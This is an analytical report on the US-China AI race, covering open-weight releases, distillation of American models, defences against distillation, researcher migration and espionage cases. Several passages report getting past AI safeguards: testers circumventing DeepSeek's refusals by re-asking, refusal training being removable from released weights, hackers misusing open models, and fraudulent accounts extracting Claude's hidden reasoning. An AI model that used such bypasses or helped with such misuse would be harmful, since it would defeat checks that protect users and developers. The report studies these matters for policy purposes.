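Unlike a research paper, a release of open weights gives a follower a working model the same day. But most of the best open models of 2026 are Chinese, so open releases mainly spread capability from China, which is behind in frontier AI.

### What a release transfers

People who run an open model on their own servers pay only for the computing and send no data to the developer. They can also keep training the model on their own data, which costs far less than pretraining a new one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* (Homeland Security Newswire) reports that Singapore's flagship national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. People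 who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, which a Japanese government programme helped to fund, found that it was built on DeepSeek V3.

Followers can also use an open model to generate unlimited training data for other models. The owner of a closed model can hide its reasoning, limit requests and ban accounts, but the developer of an open model can't do this to people who run copies on their own servers. DeepSeek used R1's reasoning to train smaller models built on Qwen and on Llama, a family of open models from the American company Meta.

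The release leaves out most of what a follower would need to make the next model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese developers usually keep their training data, data-preparation software and training code private. Rakuten can adapt DeepSeek V3, but it has to wait for another release or pay for its own pretraining to get a much stronger base model.

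Open weights don't come with the chips needed to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each. Holding one copy in memory takes about ten Nvidia H200s, and serving millions of people takes many more. Open weights therefore do more to equalise the quality of the models countries can use than the number of copies they can run.

### Why nobody can recall a release

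The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Users can copy and share the weights, and run the model on private systems that nobody monitors.

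Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, AISI's testers got round the refusals without undoing the training, by asking again a few times. According to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

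A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability before release. Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes misuse harder, though a skilled user could try to train the ability back in.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated that from 2023 to October 2025, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months. That is much shorter than China's average lag of seven months over nearly the same period, partly because some of the best open models then were American, especially Meta's.

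Since January 2026, the average lag has been four months, according to Epoch AI, and the average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 8 points. The American record rises by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap normally represents almost seven months of progress. Four months is therefore probably at the low end of reasonable estimates.

AISI found that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks by themselves. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence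 because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The results also don't show that open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. Barry later estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

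Defenders have about this long to prepare before similar abilities spread, and those abilities may be cheaper by then. At list prices, a long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

### What remains of a national lead

Suppose the best American model is closed and the best Chinese model is open and six months behind. A Japanese company that has never trained a model can then use the Chinese one. Japan can therefore use models as good as China's, even though it might need years to build one itself. The American lead in usable models is then only six months over nearly every country.

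A Chinese release can shorten the American lead over China only indirectly, because China already had the model. Chinese laboratories build on one another's releases and so improve faster. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google published the weights of its best model, however, the American lead in usable models could disappear in a day.

The United States also gains from Chinese releases. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase use Chinese models on local servers, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up whose agents automate office work, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to MiniMax's M2.7. It still uses Anthropic's models for work that customers are waiting for, and its founder says he would use them for everything if cost didn't matter.

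In July 2026, Chinese models had more than 60 per cent of the usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. That is probably well above their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. Chinese consumer apps still trail American ones outside China.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese developers give up revenue by publishing their weights, but many of them would struggle to earn much anyway. Luong reports that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. Many customers abroad don't want to send their data to China, and open weights let them run the model on servers in their own country. Open weights also help a company that is short of chips, because its users can run the model on other people's hardware.

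Wide use has longer-term benefits. According to Luong, each group of new users improves and adapts the models, which attracts more users, and China gains influence over technical standards. The Chinese government supports this with subsidies, and President Xi Jinping called in July for China to "encourage open source and openness". But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness.

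Popularity has not made these companies profitable. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, sees no clear path to profit for any Chinese AI lab and expects them to keep losing money for years unless they change strategy.

### Signs of a turn towards closed models

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, without publishing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an interface, so the change is less abrupt than this contrast suggests. Alibaba has also promised smaller versions of Qwen 4, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

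A month earlier, the Chinese government had proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk reads the draft as covering any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. By late October, four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold, but none had reached the training threshold.

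China's draft export rule would still allow open releases. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the government could later tighten licensing. If it did, companies and governments abroad would keep the models they had downloaded but might get no new ones. Developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

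### The American dispute

American officials began considering restrictions on Chinese models more seriously after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), they discussed limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings, which would discourage businesses from using the models but would not ban them.

The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The evidence so far suggests that this would not effectively block American access to their technology, although the article claims it would. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and still offers its models through Amazon's cloud service.

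Reports of an outright ban led Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies to publish a letter opposing any ban on open weights. OpenAI signed a few days later. According to CEPA, the companies argued that closed models can also be hacked or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They said open models let many more researchers look for weaknesses, as open-source software does.

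The comparison with software is only partly convincing. A programmer can read open-source code and correct it, but nobody can yet find most of a model's flaws by reading its weights. If researchers find a flaw by testing, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run them.

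Anthropic opposed the ban too, but it wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told AI companies on 4 August that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that formal regulation would hold back the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. He may be right about detailed rules, but testing before release matters most for open models, because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards.

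Congress has concentrated on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would also bar the Defense Department from using models substantially derived from Chinese ones (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Neither bill had become law by mid-October, and the government had not imposed a general ban. The rules on derived models could be hard to enforce because a supplier might not disclose which model it started from.

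Businesses that use Chinese models object to replacing them mainly because of the cost. When Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same shopping website, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and China's Kimi K3 cost $11.91, but OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35. For simple work, some companies could switch to a cheap American model without paying more.

### What a ban would change

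A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would do little to slow the laboratories that make them, because it would neither block distillation nor limit the laboratories' access to rented chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects efforts to block distillation to affect smaller updates first, and limits on rented chips to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Chinese companies would lose some American customers, but they may earn little from those who already run the models on their own servers.

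American developers would gain some of the customers that Chinese companies lost, and could spend the extra revenue on chips, which might lengthen the lead slightly. But higher prices could slow AI adoption by American businesses, and Jeffrey Ding considers adoption more important than being first.

A ban would also have little effect on misuse, since criminals and foreign hackers could keep using their copies. A ban makes more sense for government systems, where officials may not want to depend on a Chinese supplier even if the model runs on American servers.

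Restricting American open models would protect the lead only if they were better than the ones China already has. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the version of DeepSeek's R1 released that May. Restricting models like gpt-oss-120b would keep little from China and would make foreign developers who want open weights even more dependent on Chinese models.

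## How much distillation contributes

Almost everyone agrees that Chinese laboratories gain something by distilling closed American models, but estimates of how much this shortens the American lead range from more than six months to an amount too small to measure easily.

### Why worked answers are cheaper than trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a right answer before the training software can reward it. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it will generate an average of 10 million tokens for every success. A stronger model that solves the problem reliably can supply a correct solution in 10,000 tokens. The weaker model can also learn more from this solution, because it can train on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single score for the whole attempt.

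Distillation and reinforcement learning work best together. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, learns from differences in score within a group of 16 answers to the same problem. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, more than 98 per cent of these groups contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from them. If training on a stronger model's solutions first raises its success rate to one in four, 99 per cent of the groups contain a right answer, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further. Developers call the initial training on solutions a cold start.

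American frontier companies have no stronger model to distil. They now spend more than half of their computing resources on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower that distils their models gets part of the result without repeating that work.

Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation used to mean, specifically, training a student model to match the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough information to do this, so outsiders have to train on the text alone.

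They can still use that text in several ways. CNAS lists writing new training examples, obtaining the model's reasoning, cleaning existing data, and grading the student's answers during reinforcement learning. This grading is useful for tasks that simple software can't score. For example, it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a model has rewritten a large program in another language with every feature intact.

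### What the experiments show

The best public evidence of how much distillation contributes comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's answers to train much smaller models. One small model's score on a popular maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples, according to Hindustan Times. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with four distilled versions of Qwen2.5. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions.

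| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the smallest student keeps 86 per cent of its teacher's score. It does far worse on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing would earn 25 per cent. R1 beats guessing by 46.5 points, the 32-billion-parameter student by 37 and the smallest by only 9. A small model can evidently learn how to work through maths problems, but it can hold less scientific knowledge.

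Epoch AI also estimated that an ordinary model would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the students on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. The large difference between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on either. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, provides broader evidence. It beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving in tokens.

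Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If so, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would make up much of the difference through distillation but still be behind.

The poor results of very small student models probably matter little for Chinese flagships, which are huge. Narrow testing matters more, because a developer can choose requests that resemble a particular benchmark, and the resulting model may do well on it without being as good overall. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests of knowledge.

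Distillation also works less well for skills that a model has to practise. A student model trained on a stronger model's solutions mostly sees what to do after good decisions. On a long task it will make its own mistakes, and it has to learn to recover from them. Lambert points out that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that the model being trained must generate them itself. He adds that a stronger model's outputs sometimes make the student worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case.

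### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). In September, it published much larger figures, which the Brazilian news outlet Exame reported in *Anthropic accuses Chinese models of using Claude without authorisation* (2026).

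| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12 million | 14 days in July |

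The September report accused five Chinese companies of collecting a total of more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

All these numbers come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified the earlier ones. All the numbers are also lower bounds, since Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects on its own services.

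The number of exchanges is a crude measure of what a company learned. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks that is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Some of the later exchanges may have served another purpose. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers.

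On 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), as quoted by CNAS. It promised to help American companies defend themselves and to look for ways to hold those entities accountable. On 8 September, the FBI and two other security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the practice went back to 2024.

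### How the accused have responded

Moonshot argues that Kimi K3 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to be a distilled copy. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a blog post by ignacyr, puts the two releases 37 days apart. The argument is convincing for pretraining, which takes months, but weaker for post-training, because a laboratory could train on a stronger model's answers in the last few weeks before release.

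According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic claims that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the claim, the article says.

Some critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's September 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had trained on pirated books. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models.

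The legal position is also less clear than the word "theft" implies. Toner (2026) told the Senate that all three American leaders consider the campaigns a breach of their terms of service. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that copyright, patent and trade secret law mostly don't cover a model's ordinary answers. He thinks the government would have a better case against the use of false accounts, and wants CAISI to study how much distillation contributes before Congress takes further action.

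### What the estimates assume

IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month compute lead rests partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, according to ChinaTalk. It therefore depends on how many times over distillation multiplies a follower's compute. The formula for converting compute into months, at IFP's growth rate, gives these results:

| Distillation is worth | Months recovered | Lead that remains |
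|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Four times | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Six times | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Ten times | 10.8 | 2.2 |

IFP's figure corresponds to a fourfold saving, which fits Epoch AI's "several-fold". Both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide. In those experiments, DeepSeek distilled its own model and had access to all of the model's reasoning. A laboratory that has to extract answers from a rival's model may learn much less from each answer, but it can choose among several American models and also use them as graders.

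Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so distillation would be shortening it by a little less than that. Khan and IFP both estimate that distillation removes about half of the gap that would otherwise exist. Their estimates in months differ mostly because they start from gaps of different sizes.

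Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the post-training of Chinese models, or that its effect on the lead would be easy to measure. He assumes that large-scale reinforcement learning now produces the best models, and notes from Chinese papers that the country's laboratories do it very well. He also sees access to American models as a substitute for chips, since a company that can't buy enough chips can pay for the models' answers instead. This last point is compatible with IFP's method, which treats distillation as extra compute.

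He was writing in February, when Anthropic's total was 16 million exchanges. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 as negligible, and Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's best models despite its small share. But at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. They may have been shorter, and nobody outside the company knows what it took from other American models.

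Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and expects that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese laboratories much. He says distilled answers mainly provide the cold start for reinforcement learning, which then produces the large gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained without a cold start, although less efficiently. Millidge thinks the harder problems are building varied environments and scoring answers accurately, and that a laboratory has to solve these itself.

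He also points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper and easier, and Millidge says Zyphra does too, for the same reason.

CNAS draws the opposite conclusion from the state of China's data industry. It notes that China has few equivalents of the American companies that sell expert answers and training environments, and suspects that distillation has filled the gap. Both views could be right at different times. If Chinese laboratories lost access to American models, they would at first lack the answers those models provide, then replace some of them as they hired experts and built environments. IFP estimates how much distillation helps now, while Millidge mostly describes what laboratories could do without it.

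Benchmark scores haven't settled the dispute. According to SCSP's approximate readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. The largest known distillation campaigns came later. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported rose more than tenfold between February and September 2026, but from January to July the Chinese lag shortened only from about seven months to five. This suggests each extra million exchanges adds little. Alternatively, distillation could have been offsetting a growing chip shortage, or data collected in the summer might not yet have been used in a released model.

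The pattern across skills is just as ambiguous. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax's distillation campaign concentrated on agentic coding, where Chinese models are closest to American ones. But CNAS accepts that Chinese companies may have put more of their own effort into coding because it is commercially valuable.

### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new measures had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The measures mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic considers the most valuable material for training a rival. Anthropic restricts how that reasoning can move between accounts, uses automatic filters to block attempts to extract it, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic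 strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI has made similar changes and says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent, according to ChinaTalk.

Protecting Claude from copying may cost Anthropic about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic says its filters wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. Since 24 September, it has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake, according to Clubic's *Anthropic thinks it has found how to protect Claude from its copiers*. A company would be unlikely to accept such costs purely for show, though Anthropic also gains if the measures weaken a competitor.

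Anthropic's results come from its own evaluations, and it expects attackers to eventually get round the measures. Even if the figures are right, cutting the data by 99 per cent would not necessarily cut the benefit by as much. A 90 per cent cut to the 180 million messages in the September report would leave 18 million, more than the whole February total. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million. At Lambert's rate, that is 18 to 45 billion tokens, still several times what it took to distil R1, although the remaining messages might contain much less reasoning.

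The measures also protect some skills better than others. Hiding the reasoning works well for a maths problem whose answer is a single number. But a programmer who pays for code has to receive it, and a computer can test whether it works, so ChinaTalk expects coding to remain exposed to distillation. Chinese laboratories also still have the data they collected before October, which will lose value only gradually as American models improve.

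### What the next year of releases should show

If distillation matters as much as IFP estimates and the defences against it work, the American lead should grow. Epoch AI's trend line for the best American models, extended at 14 points a year, reaches about 177 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in July 2027, a year after Kimi K3. The table shows how good the best Chinese model would be by then under different assumptions.

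| Effect of losing distillation | American lead in July 2027 | Best Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | About 170 |
| Half of IFP's estimate | 9.75 months | About 166 |
| All of IFP's estimate | 13 months | About 162 |

Even if IFP is right, the last row is unlikely within a year, because old data and some access would remain. It would require Chinese progress to slow from almost 20 points a year in early 2026 to about 5. A score near 166 is a more realistic result that would support IFP's view. One model's score could mislead, since Epoch AI's margin of error for K3 is about 2.5 points either way, but several releases from different companies should be enough to distinguish 166 from 170. If American companies speed up or hold back their own releases, the comparison has to use their actual releases as the baseline.

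A wider lead would not prove that the new defences against distillation were the cause, because the American limit on renting chips took effect in November 2026, only weeks later. If Chan is right, the defences should affect small updates first and the chip limit should affect flagships. Losing access to American models' reasoning should also hurt Chinese models more in maths and science than in coding, while a shortage of chips would slow progress in most fields.

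Distillation should also help some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories such as Moonshot need it more than the technology giants do, because they have less data of their own. Among the giants, ByteDance is a better comparison than Alibaba, which Anthropic has accused of the largest distillation campaign. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He thought distillation could help a company close the gap but would hardly ever let it overtake the leader.

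If Moonshot and Z.ai fall behind ByteDance once the defences are working, distillation probably accounted for much of their earlier progress. If all three fall behind American models, chips are the more likely explanation. However, ByteDance rents many of its chips abroad, and the new rule could hurt it more than its rivals. Millidge's view implies that any slip should be temporary, because Chinese laboratories would spend more on human experts and environments and then recover. MiniMax and Z.ai are listed companies, so some of that spending might appear in their accounts before it improves their models.

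## Movement of researchers and espionage

Anthropic and OpenAI can limit what customers extract from their models, but rivals can still get the methods for building the next model by hiring staff who know them or stealing files that describe them.

### What recruits and thieves can carry

A new recruit brings know-how, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running and the ability to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Thieves usually take secrets that are written down, such as training code, chip designs or records of failed experiments, but they can also take the model weights if they get into the servers that store them.

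| What is carried | How well it copies | What the recipient also needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Perfectly | Chips to run the model | Months, until the recipient's own models are as good |
| Explicit secrets | Well, but methods need adapting | Chips, data and engineers | Weeks to years |
| Know-how | Only through people and practice | A laboratory to use it in | Often years, unless methods or hardware change |

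*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that stolen methods can be worth more than stolen weights because whoever acquires a method can use it in every later generation of models. The report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had stolen this technique before its publication could have made every language model it trained much more useful. But a thief without chips, data and engineers could do little with a method except sell it.

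A secret method loses its value when a better one replaces it or rivals discover it themselves. Until then, stealing a method that doubles a follower's efficiency shortens the lead by about three months at IFP's growth rate, the same as doubling the follower's chips.

The made-up example of Country A and Country B illustrates how long stolen weights matter. Country A is 30 points and six months ahead when Country B steals its best model, so the gap in usable models disappears that day. If Country B can only run the stolen model, its own models match the stolen one after six months, and by then Country A is six months ahead again. If Country B can develop the stolen model as well as it develops its own, half the gap returns in about five months and nine tenths in about seventeen. A real thief would probably fall between these cases, because it could train the model further, as users of open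 weights do, but wouldn't have the owner's training code or experience.

### Where researchers train and work

More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. In 2022, the American think tank MacroPolo found that 47 per cent of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had first degrees from China and 18 per cent from the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, up from 11 per cent three years earlier.

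Most Chinese researchers who move to the United States stay there. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 of them still were. The researchers had already settled in the United States by 2019, so the figure may overstate how many of today's students will stay.

Pay is one likely reason researchers choose American laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. American laboratories also offer researchers far more chips for experiments.

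Researchers also move from richer laboratories to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to France's Mistral. But Epoch AI doubts that movement overall favours laboratories with little compute, because researchers also move in the other direction, especially from universities to large companies.

### Why limits on movement can backfire

Suppose 100 Chinese researchers want to work in the United States and 87 of them would stay, the same share as in Carnegie's group. If the government admits them all, the United States gains 87 researchers and 13 eventually take American experience back to China. If it refuses them all, China keeps 100. Assuming all the other researchers are equally valuable, refusal helps the American lead only if each returning researcher is worth more to China than 14 who never left. If half of those refused went to other countries, each returning researcher would still have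 to be worth more than ten.

The result depends on how many foreign researchers stay. If only half did, a returning researcher would need to be worth just over three who never left, which is easier to believe. A country that makes foreign researchers unwelcome could therefore weaken the case for admitting them.

The calculation also treats researchers as interchangeable, although one person who steals a frontier model could do more damage than many ordinary researchers could offset. This risk is a good reason to restrict access to the weights but a weaker reason to exclude a whole nationality, since a foreign government can also recruit or bribe the host country's own citizens.

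Noahpinion, a newsletter by the economist Noah Smith, argues that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing Chinese AI researchers out. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. Frontier companies can afford the fee, which is less than a third of a junior researcher's yearly pay at OpenAI or Anthropic. It will be harder to afford for start-ups and for universities, where many foreign researchers begin their American careers.

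Heavy-handed enforcement can also drive people away. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department brought a series of prosecutions against American academics of Chinese origin under its China Initiative. Most of the cases failed, according to The Wire China. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 but promised to pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

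The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and on 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Unlike ordinary theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

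A former Google engineer copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

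His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, but the jury disagreed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), the lawyers also accused Google and the prosecutors of trying to turn the company's rules for employees into criminal law.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage part of the verdict against Linwei Ding. He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai later, in late 2023, and promised in his application to help China match international computing infrastructure.

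Linwei Ding's seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because the judge thought that range did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). A sentence of this length may not deter someone who hopes to build a valuable company from stolen designs. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice obtained a longer sentence, of nearly four years, for a Bay Area man who stole chip technology and sought Chinese talent-programme money.

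Linwei Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts restored.

On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. The department says one of them, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. No court has ruled on the dispute. China's Commerce Ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

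The surviving convictions establish that Linwei Ding stole the secrets, but not that the secrets helped any Chinese laboratory train a better model. A company with the stolen files would still have needed a manufacturer able to make comparable chips, and Chinese manufacturers are well behind TSMC.

### The recording device at OpenAI

A more recent case has not reached trial. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against an OpenAI employee for using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the complaint alleges that the employee, an engineer, hid a recorder in an executive meeting room in late September. His lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgement.

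Prosecutors also allege that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for a few days after his arrest, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Whether or not he is guilty, the charge concerns a kind of theft that even perfect server security would not prevent.

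Neither case involved model weights. But court cases are a poor guide to how much theft occurs, because a successful spy may never be caught and a company may prefer not to publicise a loss.

### RAND's security levels

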